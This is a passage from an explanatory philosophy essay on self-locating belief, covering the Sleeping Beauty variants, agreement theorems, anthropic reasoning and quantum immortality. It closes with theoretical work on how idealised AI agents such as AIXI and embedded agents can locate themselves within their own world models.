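The thesis is hard to accept when the numbers are lopsided. If you know that no one with your experiences is a simulation, you can be certain that you aren't one. If exactly one of the thousand observers with your experiences is a simulation, it seems you should still be *nearly* certain. Adlam replies that in the first case your certainty can rest on a third-person fact, that your experiences are incompatible with being a simulation. In the second case that is false, so the second case is not a small departure from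 the first. This explains how the two cases could differ. But Adlam still has to say that someone who feels sure of being the one simulation in a thousand is breaking no rule of reason, which many people will find harder to believe than Elga's principle.

The Prince Probability case doesn't settle the dispute either. A process brought the prince to Beauty's room on one day and not the other, so his credence is of a kind Adlam accepts. Elga's method gives Beauty the same number, as you would expect if Elga is right, but Adlam can say that Beauty is free to adopt it without being obliged to.

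The disagreement matters most for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of reality. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) treats self-locating uncertainty as rare in older physics but everywhere in a quantum universe, where almost all our beliefs outside fundamental physics are probably about which branch we are in. Physicists test quantum theory using the Born rule, which gives the probability of each result. If all the results occur, these probabilities may have to be credences about which branch we are in.

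Adlam and Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that you can't get probabilities from proportions of branches. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, there isn't yet a 43% probability of anything. You get a probability only when someone picks a marble, and nothing picks a branch. A defender could follow Srednicki and Hartle and add a distribution over observers to the theory. Adlam and Barandes reply that branches and observers emerge from the laws of the many-worlds theory, so a distribution over them can't be one of its basic laws, just as it can't be a basic law of chemistry that tables are yellow.

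## Can people who tell each other everything still rationally disagree?

If halfers are right, Beauty and Prince Probability, the outsider who finds her awake, can disagree about the coin after telling each other everything they know. This is surprising given a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976). The theorem applies to people with a common *prior*, meaning that they would have the same credences if they had the same information. If two such people's credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal.

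Something is *common knowledge* between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. For example, if Ruth and Bob both see a glass break, and see each other watching, it is common knowledge between them that it broke.

Suppose Ruth's credence in a claim A is *q*₁ and Bob's is *q*₂, and that this is common knowledge. Let *p* be their common prior, and let C be the set of possible worlds that their common knowledge leaves open. The proof that *q*₁ = *q*₂ is short:

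1. Ruth's private information divides C into smaller sets, and she knows which of them contains the actual world.
2. Her credence in A must be *q*₁ whichever of these sets she is in. Otherwise it wouldn't be common knowledge that it is *q*₁.
3. So A takes up the same share, *q*₁, of each smaller set, and therefore of C as a whole: *q*₁ = *p*(A and C) / *p*(C).
4. Bob's information divides C differently, but the same reasoning shows that *q*₂ equals the same fraction.

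Two people can know each other's credences and still rationally disagree. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely possibilities, which we can think of as cards numbered 1 to 4. Ruth and Bob win a prize if the card is 1 or 4. Ruth learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The card is in fact 1. Ruth's credence that they have won is 1/2, Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. But as far as Bob knows, the card might be 3. In that case Ruth would know only that it was 3 or 4, so she couldn't tell whether Bob's credence was 1/3 or 1. Bob therefore doesn't know that Ruth knows his credence.

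They can fix this by talking. Suppose Bob announces that his credence is 1/3, and Ruth replies that hers is still 1/2. If the card had been 3, Ruth would have learned from Bob's announcement that it wasn't 4, and her credence would have dropped to 0. So Bob can rule out 3, and his credence rises to 1/2.

In real life, people who respect each other often go on disagreeing. Aumann thought this might count against the assumption of a common prior, but that it might also happen because people suspect each other of biased reasoning.

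### Who you are can be evidence about the world

Aumann's theorem is about uncentered propositions. It doesn't extend to every centered one, since Bob and Lingens can tell each other everything and still have different credences in "I am Lingens". Caie (2016), in *Agreement Theorems for Self-Locating Belief*, shows that people with self-locating beliefs can also disagree about *uncentered* propositions, even if they have a common prior and their credences are common knowledge.

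His example has two possible worlds and two agents, who exist in both worlds. They share this prior:

| | I am agent 1 | I am agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 is actual | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| World 2 is actual | 3/8 | 1/8 |

Each agent then learns who it is and nothing else. Their credences in world 1 become:

agent 1: (1/8) / (1/8 + 3/8) = 1/4

agent 2: (3/8) / (3/8 + 1/8) = 3/4

Each agent would have the same information and the same credences in either world, so all of this can be common knowledge. Talking won't resolve their disagreement, because each already knows everything the other could say.

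The two agents disagree because their prior connects who one is with what the world is like. On this prior, "I am agent 1" is evidence for world 2, and "I am agent 2" is evidence for world 1. Agent 2 knows that the other agent is agent 1, but that is true in both worlds and so isn't evidence for either.

Aumann's proof doesn't work here because the agents aren't dividing up the same set of possibilities. Agent 1's knowledge leaves open {(world 1, agent 1), (world 2, agent 1)}, and agent 2's leaves open {(world 1, agent 2), (world 2, agent 2)}. These sets have no members in common, although neither agent is mistaken about anything. If the agents had only uncentered beliefs and neither was mistaken, their sets would have to overlap, since both would contain the actual world.

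The philosopher John Leslie argued in 1997 that probabilities could differ between observers in this way, but his example doesn't show it. In it, someone randomly divides a hundred women into a group of 95 and a group of 5, then tosses a coin to decide which to call "the Heads group". Leslie claimed that a woman in the Heads group should be 95% confident that it is the larger one, even if nobody has told her its name, while an outsider should be only 50% confident.

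Bostrom (1999) points out in *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* that this confuses two beliefs. The woman should be 95% confident that *her* group is the larger one. But if she doesn't know that her group is the Heads group, she should be only 50% confident that the *Heads group* is larger, like the outsider. If she learns that she is in the Heads group, her confidence should rise to 95%. If an outsider picks her at random from the hundred women and learns that she is in the Heads group, he should also be 95% confident. If he deliberately picked her from the larger group, he will be certain, but he can tell her how he picked her, and then she will be certain too.

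Bostrom then gives an example that does work. A machine tosses a fair coin in an otherwise empty world, and creates ten people if it lands heads or one person if it lands tails. These people are "the group". There is also one other person, the bookie, who exists either way. Everyone knows all this, and knows whether they are the bookie or in the group. If they reason as though they were random samples from everyone who exists, the bookie had a 1/11 chance of being the bookie if the coin landed heads, and a 1/2 chance if it landed tails. So the credences in heads are:

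bookie: (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/2) = 2/13, or about 15%

group: (10/11) / (10/11 + 1/2) = 20/31, or about 65%

Bostrom doesn't find this paradoxical, because the bookie knows "I am the bookie" and the others don't. He also shows that they can't all expect to profit by betting against each other. Suppose each person in the group will pay the bookie some amount if the coin landed heads, and the bookie will pay each of them a dollar if it landed tails. At 55 cents, each group member expects to break even. The bookie does too, because she thinks heads is unlikely but would collect from ten people if it happened.

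### When full sharing guarantees agreement

Caie also proves three theorems about when agreement is guaranteed among what he calls *epistemic confidants*. It is common knowledge among confidants what each of them knows, and that each is perfectly introspective. This introspection has to include the first-person kind, because Lingens might know exactly what Lingens knows without realising that this is what *he himself* knows.

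The theorems also use the idea of an *unbiased* prior, which Caie calls "center-indifferent". Within any one world, it gives you the same credence of being each of the people there. The prior in his two-agent example was biased, because in world 1 it made you three times as likely to be agent 2 as agent 1. In simplified form, the theorems are:

- Confidants who share an unbiased prior agree on every uncentered proposition, as long as everyone they might have been, before they learned anything, is also one of the confidants.
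- For any set of possible situations, there is some prior, perhaps a biased one, that would make any confidants who shared it agree on every uncentered proposition.
- Confidants who share an unbiased prior also agree on every uncentered proposition if each can say, "It is common knowledge among us what *I* know." Caie calls such people *epistemic peers*.

The first theorem is weaker than it might seem, as an example from Caie, in *Agreement and Updating For Self-Locating Belief*, shows. We can adapt it to the library. In world 1, only Lingens has lost his memory. In world 2, Lingens and Lauben have both lost their memories, and they can't tell their situations apart. Bob knows who he is, but neither he nor Lingens knows which world is actual. Their knowledge leaves open:

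Lingens: {(world 1, Lingens), (world 2, Lingens), (world 2, Lauben)}

Bob: {(world 1, Bob), (world 2, Bob)}

If all of these possibilities start out equally likely, Lingens's credence in world 2 is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/2. Changing how likely the two worlds are doesn't help. If the prior gives *x* to being each person in world 1 and *y* to being each person in world 2, the two credences in world 2 are:

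Lingens: 2*y* / (*x* + 2*y*)

Bob: *y* / (*x* + *y*)

These are equal only if *x* or *y* is 0. Yet Lingens and Bob are confidants by Caie's definition, because each knows what the other knows in either world. The first theorem doesn't apply to them because, for all Lingens knows, he is Lauben, who isn't a confidant since Bob doesn't know whether Lauben has lost his memory.

A biased prior can make Lingens and Bob agree. Suppose the prior makes being Lingens in world 2 and being Lauben in world 2 each half as likely as being Lingens in world 1. Lingens's credence in world 2 is then 1/2, and so is Bob's if the prior makes his two possibilities equally likely.

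Caie thinks there is at least one rational way of setting credences on which confidants always agree about uncentered propositions. He argues that confidants have the same evidence about the world, because they have shared everything that bears on it, and that at least one rational rule gives people the same credence in a claim whenever they have the same evidence for it. If he is right, rationality can't require everyone to start with an unbiased prior.

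### Esme, her duplicate and Adam

Caie uses the same principle to argue against both thirders and Lewisian halfers. On Sunday night, researchers put Esme to sleep in a red room and toss a fair coin. She wakes up on Monday either way, but if the coin lands tails, they also make a perfect duplicate of her, who wakes up in a blue room. Anyone who wakes keeps her eyes shut for a moment, then opens them and learns who she is from the color of the room. Adam sits awake in a third room throughout. He learns nothing about the coin, but at every stage he and Esme can each work out what the other knows.

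With her eyes shut, Esme is in much the same position as Beauty before anyone tells her the day. Opening them in the red room is like hearing that it is Monday. Caie argues that the presence of Adam shouldn't change her credences, since he knows nothing special about the coin. So the usual answers about Beauty give these credences in heads:

| | Esme, eyes shut | Esme, seeing the red room | Adam |
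|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Double halfer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

On the thirder view, Esme disagrees with Adam until she opens her eyes, and on Lewis's view she disagrees with him afterwards. Esme and Adam are confidants at both stages by Caie's definition, so his principle counts against both views. Double halfers avoid the problem, at least in this case.

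A thirder could object that Esme isn't a confidant of Adam's while her eyes are shut. She knows that Adam knows what *Esme* knows, but she can't say "Adam knows what *I* know", because she can't rule out being the duplicate, and Adam doesn't know whether there is a duplicate. If confidants have to be able to say this about themselves, the thirder's disagreement no longer counts against the principle. This objection doesn't help Lewis, because once Esme sees the red room she knows who she is and can say it.

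Caie replies with a version in which Esme and Adam talk. They wear earbuds, and a computer reads their words aloud in an artificial voice. If Esme has a duplicate, both women hear Adam's answers and say the same words at the same time, so he hears one voice whether or not there is a duplicate. They keep talking until neither can tell the other anything new. Caie finds it hard to believe that they still haven't shared their evidence about the coin.

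But the conversation has the same weakness as Bob's announcement over the loudspeaker. Esme can't tell Adam whether she is the woman he knows as Esme, and Adam doesn't know whether he is talking to one woman or two. He would hear a voice whichever way the coin landed, so hearing a voice gives him no evidence about the toss. A thirder can say that they have exchanged a lot of information without either being able to single out the other.

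Caie also considers rejecting the principle itself. Perhaps a rational rule should make people's credences as accurate as possible, even if people with the same evidence then end up with different credences. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by squared error, and average it over everyone who might be in a given state. Three possible people could be in Esme's state while her eyes are shut: Esme after heads, Esme after tails, and the duplicate after tails. If they all have credence *x* in heads, their average error is:

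((1 − *x*)² + *x*² + *x*²) / 3

This is smallest when *x* = 1/3. Only two possibilities match Adam's state, one with heads and one with tails, so his average error is smallest at 1/2. This supports the thirder's numbers for both people, but not Lewis's, because once Esme sees the red room, her best credence by this measure is also 1/2. Caie is inclined to put evidence before accuracy here. The argument also depends on counting the two women in the tails world separately, which a halfer would question.

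### Disagreeing face to face

Now suppose the two rooms are dark and Adam enters one at random. He finds a woman who doesn't know whether she is Esme or the duplicate. If the coin had landed heads, he would have had a 1/2 chance of finding the room empty. So, like Prince Probability, he should now have a credence of 1/3 in heads.

A thirder will say that the woman's credence was already 1/3. Adam was equally likely to choose her room whoever she was, so his arrival gives her no evidence about the coin, and she and Adam agree. On Lewis's view, her credence was 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 for the same reason. She and Adam will then keep disagreeing however long they talk, even though each knows exactly how the other reasons.

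Double halfers have a harder time avoiding the disagreement in this case. If they use only the uncentered part of the woman's evidence, that *someone* in her situation has a visitor, her credence in heads falls to 1/3 and she agrees with Adam. But her credence would also have fallen to 1/3 if he hadn't come, which is the same problem as with the black and white rooms. The local shifting rule avoids this problem by keeping her credence at 1/2, but then she and Adam disagree again.

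In 2015, John Pittard used a variant of Sleeping Beauty to argue that halfers should accept disagreements of this kind. One defense of such disagreements is that the two people are assigning probabilities to different events. Imagine repeating the experiment a thousand times. Adam finds someone about 750 times, and the coin has landed heads in 250 of these, or a third. Now suppose the woman could follow *herself* through all thousand runs. Adam would visit her about 500 times, and the coin would have landed heads in half of them. In the other 250 of his 750 meetings, he meets the other woman. On this view, she can't convey to him that he has met *her* in particular, because either woman could say "This is me."

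The frequencies are right, but they depend on following one person through the repeated copying. Of everyone who receives a visit, a third will have been in a heads run, as Adam expects. So the frequencies support a credence of 1/2 only if there is a further fact about which of the women is "me" each time. Someone who believes there is such a fact may accept this, but the frequencies can't be a reason to believe that there is one.

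People who use the self-sampling assumption can also disagree face to face if they have different reference classes. Suppose 100 women and either 100 or 400 men come to a dance, with both numbers of men equally likely, and each woman gets a male partner. A man whose reference class is the men was certain to get a partner if there were 100 men, but had a 1/4 chance if there were 400. When he gets one, he should be 4/5 confident that there are 100. His partner's reference class is the women, and she was certain to get a partner either way, so her credence stays at 1/2. They can explain all this to each other, and she can agree that he has followed his rule correctly, but she has no reason to adopt his credence.

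If they both count themselves among everyone at the dance, they agree. Each belongs to a group of 100 people out of either 200 or 500, so the odds are:

100/200 : 100/500 = 5 : 2

Both are then 5/7 confident that there are only 100 men. They also agree if they add the self-indication assumption. The numbers of men and women with partners are the same either way, so both have a credence of 1/2.

Bostrom's bookie uses one reference class for everyone, and something similar happens if she bets with just one person from the group. That person learns that they were chosen. Their chance of being chosen was 1/11 if the coin landed heads and 1/2 if it landed tails, so their credence in heads drops to 2/13, the same as hers.

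A shared reference class doesn't help as much with Esme and Adam. If Adam also counts himself, there are two people in the experiment on heads and three on tails. When Esme sees the red room, the odds of heads to tails are 1/2 to 1/3 for both her and Adam, so each has a credence of 3/5 in heads. But Adam has been in the same room all along and has learned nothing about the coin, so he seems to have no reason to think it probably landed heads.

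### Can evidence be private?

Quantum theory provides a dramatic example of evidence that one person might be unable to share with another. Caie includes Lewis's paper "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?" (2004) among works that discuss this kind of evidence. Suppose you survive twenty rounds with a device that has a 1/2 chance of killing you each time, depending on a quantum event. If there is only one world, the chance of this was (1/2)^20, about one in a million, but if the many-worlds interpretation is true, you were certain to survive in some branch. If you should therefore have expected to find yourself alive, your survival is very strong evidence for many worlds, and if you started out undecided, you should now favor it by about a million to one.

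A friend who watched doesn't get this evidence. In nearly all the branches she sees you die, so on either theory she had about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing you survive. You can tell her you are now convinced, but she already knew you would be if you survived.

Many defenders of the many-worlds interpretation deny that you should have expected to survive. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* divides the interpretation's defenders into "immortalists", such as Max Tegmark, and "mortalists", such as Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace. Mortalists think you are in the same position as someone in a single world where things happen by chance. If they are right, your survival was equally unlikely on both theories, so it isn't evidence for either, and you and your friend agree. Papineau (2004), in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, argues that the difficulties Lewis raises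 about probability in many worlds are insubstantial. Papineau also denies that a related "many minds" view should make people less afraid of death.

So we can either accept that some evidence about the world can't be passed on, or reject the rules for belief that imply this. Caie thinks the first option would be radical, because evidence for an uncentered proposition is just something that counts in its favor, and we should be able to tell other people what that is.

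In a later version of the same essay, Bostrom gives a less mysterious reason why a speaker and a hearer might draw different conclusions. Other people's observations become evidence for you only once you hear about them. If you learn that Mr. Ping sees a red room, what you should conclude depends on why you heard about him rather than Mr. Pong, who sees a green one. Mr. Ping can know his own observation directly, so he doesn't have to ask why he found out about it.

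This explains how the same words can support different conclusions. It also suggests that the speaker and hearer can try to resolve their disagreement by discussing how the report reached the hearer. That settled Leslie's case, but it doesn't help the halfer in the dark room, because she and Adam both know exactly how he came to be there. Her view therefore requires a more private kind of evidence than the thirder's does. On the thirder view, Esme disagrees with Adam only while they can't single each other out. Caie notes that the thirder answer is compatible with agreement among epistemic peers, while Lewis's halfer answer isn't.

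This counts in favor of the thirders but doesn't settle the matter, because the self-indication assumption, which lets the dancers agree, also leads to the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion. Even if the physicists all agreed with him, they could still be wrong to skip the experiment.

Adlam would question the assumption of a common prior. If rationality doesn't determine how you should divide your credence among the people you might be in a single world, two people can start with different priors without either making a mistake, and Aumann's theorem doesn't apply to them. They could still choose to agree, since by Caie's second theorem there is always a prior that would allow it. But a person who preferred a different prior wouldn't be obliged to switch.

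## How can an agent find itself in its own model of the world?

Someone who builds an artificial agent has to choose a prior, because the agent needs one before it can learn anything. AIXI, the ideal agent in the best-known theory of this kind, uses a prior over computer programs. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. AIXI never has to work out which observer it is, because all its hypotheses are about what AIXI itself will see next.

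### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI sends out an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI considers every program that could be producing these inputs, and gives each one a starting weight of

2^−(length of the program in bits)

so each extra bit halves the weight. It then repeats three steps:

1. It discards every program that would have responded to its past actions with different inputs.
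2. It uses the remaining programs to work out how much total reward it can expect from each possible plan.
3. It takes the first action of the best plan.

No computer could carry this out exactly, even with unlimited time. Hutter meant it as a standard for judging practical agents.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare AIXI to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He may not know which game he is playing, but he doesn't have to think about himself, because he isn't in the game.

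Suppose we connect AIXI to the camera and wheels of one robot in the warehouse. One of its programs might simulate the whole warehouse and output what robot 3's camera records, while another might run the same simulation and output what robot 4's camera records. AIXI treats these as two separate hypotheses and discards one as soon as the cameras record different things. So it can learn, in effect, which robot's camera it is connected to, without forming a separate belief about who or where it is.

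However, AIXI can't represent itself as one of the things in the warehouse. Suppose it is running on a laptop on one of the shelves (ignoring the fact that no laptop could run it). It seems that AIXI could see the laptop through the camera, tamper with it, and notice that its inputs changed. But AIXI's programs take its actions as given and don't model what produces them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI assumes nothing in the environment can overwrite its way of choosing actions. It could learn that hitting the laptop with a hammer would make the picture go black, but it would expect to go on choosing actions afterwards.

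### Moving the agent inside

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives in the world she is trying to affect. Emmy is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything else, so the world can change how she thinks. The world is also so much bigger than she is that it may contain copies of her. If two robots have the same program and memories, it is unclear which camera provides "the" input or which wheels carry out "the" action.

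*Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes the Heating Up game, in which an agent faces a box of ten prizes. The agent can take one prize by action P, or all ten by action X, which cracks the box open. Working out how to do X takes a huge amount of computation. The box destroys all the prizes if its thermometer detects too much heat from the agent, so the agent needs to consider how hot it will get from thinking.

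A commenter on So8res (2015), *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, the post in which Soares announced the paper, asked why the agent couldn't learn about this from its observations, for example with sensors that detect heat from its own hardware. Such sensors could warn the agent that it was overheating, but in Hutter's framework the environment receives only the agent's actions. Two agents might both do X, one after a long calculation and the other because it already knew how. The real box would destroy the first agent's prizes and not the second's, but Hutter's environment must respond to both in the same way.

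Soares also shows that an AIXI-like predictor can give zero probability to its own existence if we limit it to computations it can actually carry out. Suppose it considers only programs that run for at most *t* steps per turn. The predictor has to run many of these programs each turn, so it takes more than *t* steps itself. Simulating any world that contains the predictor therefore also takes more than *t* steps per turn, so no such world is among its hypotheses.

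The obvious way to bring AIXI into its world is to have it predict its own actions along with its inputs. Wyeth and Hutter study such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. They consider a very simple environment that sends each action back as the next input. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the predictions joint AIXI uses never become reliable, although a person would spot the rule at once. In the proof, an adversary chooses these actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also show that a small adjustment to the probabilities lets the agent learn any computable, deterministic environment.

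AIXI also can't have a correct hypothesis about a world that contains a second AIXI, since its hypotheses are all computable and AIXI isn't. And if two agents each try to predict the other by simulating it, the simulations never end. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute avoided this problem with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It answers at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the version of AIXI that uses this oracle, but point out that this version still needs unlimited computing power.

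*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work with agents that have beliefs about whole universes that include the agents themselves. These agents start out favoring universes with short descriptions. Describing a hundred robots that share one program takes fewer bits than describing a hundred with different programs, so such an agent expects others to resemble it and treats its own actions as evidence about what they will do. Yet each of its hypotheses still predicts what *this* agent will do and see. The agent is now part of its model, but the model doesn't identify where the agent is, because the hypotheses were about the agent's own actions and inputs from the start.

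### Connecting the model to the camera

Suppose we give a robot a third-person model of the warehouse instead, with every robot's position and the light falling on every camera. The model doesn't predict the robot's next input until we add a rule that identifies which part of the model produces that input. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), Bensinger calls such a rule a bridge hypothesis if the agent can be uncertain about it and revise it. Bridge hypotheses are one approach to *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an agent can learn about a world that contains it.

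Bensinger's example is a simple agent named Cai, who sees four patches of color at a time, each of them cyan, yellow or magenta. Cai supposes that the world is a 3×3 grid of black, white and gray tiles, that it is the tile in the middle, and that the four patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen so far:

- **Hypothesis A.** Black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and gray tiles look magenta. The tiles change according to two rules, each with an exception.
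- **Hypothesis B.** The colors work in the same way, except that a gray tile to the north looks cyan. The tiles change according to a single rule, that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades.

Hypothesis A has a simpler bridge but more complex physics than Hypothesis B. They make different predictions about what Cai will see next, so Cai needs some way to weigh one kind of complexity against the other. If Cai doesn't penalize complicated bridges, it could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of the apricot's atoms to some part of Cai's experience. If Cai accepts only the simplest bridges, it will conclude that the world consists of things shaped just like its own experiences.

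Cai's bridge specifies where in the world Cai is and how the tiles there show up in Cai's experience. The first part is the self-location discussed so far. The second is easy to overlook in people, who rarely wonder how their eyes process light, but an agent that can replace its own sensors or move to new hardware may often need to revise it.

In a follow-up, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger calls bridge hypotheses "extremely awkward", partly because we might penalize their complexity too much or too little compared with that of physical hypotheses. Soares raises the problem that before we can list the worlds an agent might be in, we have to define what it means for a world to contain a given program, and nobody has done this well.

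### How many bits does it take to find you?

We can put both kinds of complexity on one scale by measuring them in bits. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, shows why a theory of the world should have to pay for the observer's location. Suppose you write out all the binary numbers in order:

1 10 11 100 101 110 111 1000 …

A very short program can print a sequence that contains every finite string of bits, including a description of our universe if a finite string can describe it. But you can't use this program as a theory of everything to predict what you will observe unless you know where in the sequence you are, and specifying that takes about as many bits as describing the whole universe.

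Hutter's solution is to treat each theory as a pair of programs. The first generates a universe, and the second extracts your observations from it. Among the pairs that reproduce your observations exactly, he chooses the one with the smallest total length.

For ordinary theories, specifying the observer's location takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun from a list ordered by age takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes another 3 bits, and picking out one person from seven billion takes 33. The total is 111 bits, whereas Hutter guesses that a straightforward program for known physics would take about 160,000. Moving people out of the center of the universe therefore made our theories slightly longer, because they now have to specify where the observer is, but much better overall.

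Hutter also explains why shorter programs should count for more. Suppose we start by treating all programs up to some great length *L* as equally likely. A program of length *l* still works if we add meaningless bits after its end, and there are about 2^(*L* − *l*) ways of doing this. Each bit we save therefore doubles the number of programs that do the same job. So if it takes *n* bits to generate a world and *k* more to locate an observer in it, being that observer in that world gets a weight of

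2^−(*n* + *k*)

Now suppose two robots in the warehouse have had exactly the same inputs. It takes 4 bits to locate the one by the door and 7 bits to locate the one at the back of an aisle. Then the odds that you are the robot by the door are:

2^−(*n* + 4) : 2^−(*n* + 7) = 8 : 1

This gives you a credence of 8/9 that you are by the door. Elga's principle would give 1/2, since both robots belong to the same world and can't tell their situations apart.

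The method has some attractive consequences. If no locating program is the beginning of another, their weights of 2^−*k* add up to at most 1, so a world's total weight can't exceed 2^−*n*, however many observers it contains. This would block the reasoning of the presumptuous philosopher, who favored a theory by a trillion to one just because it implied more observers. The method can also handle infinitely many robots. A robot couldn't give equal credence to being each one, because equal credences above zero would add up to infinity. Some people also hope that Boltzmann brains, which form by chance in a vast universe, take so many bits to locate that you needn't worry about being one.

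The trouble is that the two robots don't seem to differ in any way that should matter. Both are equally real, and one of them is just easier to describe. Suppose someone offers each robot $10 if it is by the door, but will charge it $40 if it isn't. By the method's odds, each robot should expect to gain:

8/9 × $10 − 1/9 × $40 = about $4.44

Both robots accept, and between them they lose $30. If we repeat this every day, they lose $30 every day.

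The lengths also depend on the programming language, and some languages need fewer bits to locate the robot in the aisle than the one by the door. The two robots get the same inputs, so their evidence can never correct a bad choice of language. People who use this kind of prior usually reply that the choice matters less as evidence comes in, but that is true only for theories that make different predictions. Even if we agreed on a language, nobody knows what the shortest programs are, and the shortest one might not divide into a part that generates the world and a part that locates the observer.

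The amount of information needed to specify a location therefore seems a good reason to reject the sequence of binary numbers as a theory of everything, but it is a much weaker reason to think that you are the robot by the door.

### True for everyone, or only here

A 2024 proposal gives the robot two logics instead of penalizing locations. Suppose three robots each have a sensor that detects red light, and one of them tries to define "my sensor sees red" as the set of worlds in which this is true. It could pick the worlds in which the first robot's sensor sees red, or the second's, or the third's. If it doesn't know which robot it is, it can't choose among these definitions, even if it knows exactly which world is actual.

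The proposal is to use "zeroth-person" logic for statements about the world, such as "The second robot's sensor sees red". These statements are true or false, and all the robots should agree about them. "My sensor sees red" belongs to first-person logic, whose statements pick out *experiences* (combinations of sensor values) instead of worlds. Such a statement is "here" if it fits the experience of the robot doing the reasoning and "absent" if it doesn't, rather than true or false.

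The sentence "*X*'s sensor sees red", where *X* is a variable for "whichever robot I am", has no truth value until we say what *X* stands for. If *X* stands for "some robot" or "every robot", all three robots will agree on the statement, so it can't help any of them work out which one it is. But we could also evaluate the sentence separately for each robot, which centered worlds let us do. The main difference between a centered world and an experience is that a centered world marks a particular robot and time, while an experience consists only of sensor values. If two robots have the same sensor values, the same first-person statements are "here" for both of them.

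According to the proposal, robots need zeroth-person statements to communicate, including with their own future selves. This is close to Moss and Stalnaker's view that speakers pass on only uncentered propositions. Using zeroth-person statements is good advice for a robot writing notes for later, but two robots standing side by side can safely tell each other "It's dark in here".

The proposal is also meant to explain why people disagree about Sleeping Beauty. On this account, 1/2 is the zeroth-person probability that the coin landed heads, and 1/3 is the first-person probability that "my sensors will see the heads side". But suppose Beauty knows that someone will show her the coin before she goes back to sleep. She will then see heads if and only if it landed heads, so by the ordinary rules of probability the two credences should be equal. The two can differ only if she may not combine the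 two kinds of probability, and then it isn't clear which she should use when offered a bet.

Expectations about the future are even harder. In a puzzle that a reader raised about the proposal, someone copies you at time 1 and shows the original "O" and the copy "C". At time 2, they copy the copy, so there are now three people. The original sees "OO", the first copy sees "CO", and the copy of the copy sees "CC". At time 0, what probability should you give to seeing each of these?

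One answer is that a robot should look in its model for everyone who will remember its present experience a moment later, and treat itself as equally likely to become each of them. This gives 1/2 for "O" and 1/2 for "C". Repeating the step gives:

OO: 1/2; CO: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4; CC: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

Suppose that "OO" is an unpleasant experience and the other two are pleasant. If someone made both copies at time 1, the same method would give 1/3 for each experience. So you should be willing to pay to have both copies made at once. That seems pointless, because the same three people would end up having the same three experiences either way. But if you just count the people at the end, your chance of seeing "OO" depends on whether someone makes another copy of the copy after you have already seen "O" or "C".

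In *Algorithmic Idealism*, a patient has paid a company to simulate him on a computer later, and wonders what he will experience. His doctor doesn't understand what he is unsure about, and tells him, "You know exactly what will be the case in the world!" A robot in the copying puzzle is in a similar position. Any other robot could do the same calculation and get the same numbers, but it would be working out what the first robot will see, not what it will see itself.

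### Robots that don't know their own names

Computer scientists were developing logics for agents with limited self-knowledge long before this. The philosopher Arthur Prior used "egocentric" for logics whose sentences describe an agent instead of a world. In such a logic, "is a logician" is a complete sentence, true of some agents and false of others. *De Re and De Dicto Knowledge in Egocentric Setting* (Naumov and Ovchinnikova, 2023) uses a more general version that Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern suggested, in which a sentence is true or false of an agent *in a world*. An agent knows in world *w* that she herself is a logician if she is a logician in every world that she can't tell apart from *w*.

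Naumov and Ovchinnikova add names that can refer to different agents in different worlds, which lets them define de dicto and de re knowledge about others. Suppose a supervisor can't tell world *w* from world *u*. In *w*, the name "Unit 7" belongs to the red robot, whose battery is flat. In *u*, it belongs to the blue robot, whose battery is flat instead. The supervisor knows de dicto that Unit 7 has a flat battery, because whichever robot has that name has a flat battery in both worlds. But she doesn't know de re that the red robot has a flat battery, because its battery is fine in *u*.

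We can define de dicto knowledge using de re knowledge and an operator meaning "it is true of the agent named *n* that …". Naumov and Ovchinnikova prove that we can't define de re knowledge using de dicto knowledge and the same operator.

An agent in these models may not know her own name. Naumov and Ovchinnikova give the example of an adopted child who never learned her birth name. But the models can't represent Perry seeing himself in the supermarket mirrors and thinking "*He* is making a mess". Perry knows de re that Perry is making a mess if Perry is making one in every world he can't rule out, and the models define his knowing that *he himself* is making a mess in the same way. The logic therefore treats de re knowledge about oneself as de se knowledge, as Hintikka did.

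This happens because the models connect worlds with worlds, and each agent stays the same agent in all of them. An agent therefore has only one candidate for itself in each world, as it does under Stalnaker's constraint. To describe a robot that knows everything about the warehouse except which robot it is, we need to connect pairs of a world and a robot, such as (*w*, robot 3) and (*w*, robot 4).

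In the 1990s, Yves Lespérance and Hector Levesque developed a logic for robots that shows how little they may need to know about coordinates. A robot that knows an object is two meters in front of it can usually go and pick it up without knowing the coordinates of either. If we write the robot's instructions using coordinates, we demand knowledge that the task doesn't require.

### Looking for a program instead of a camera

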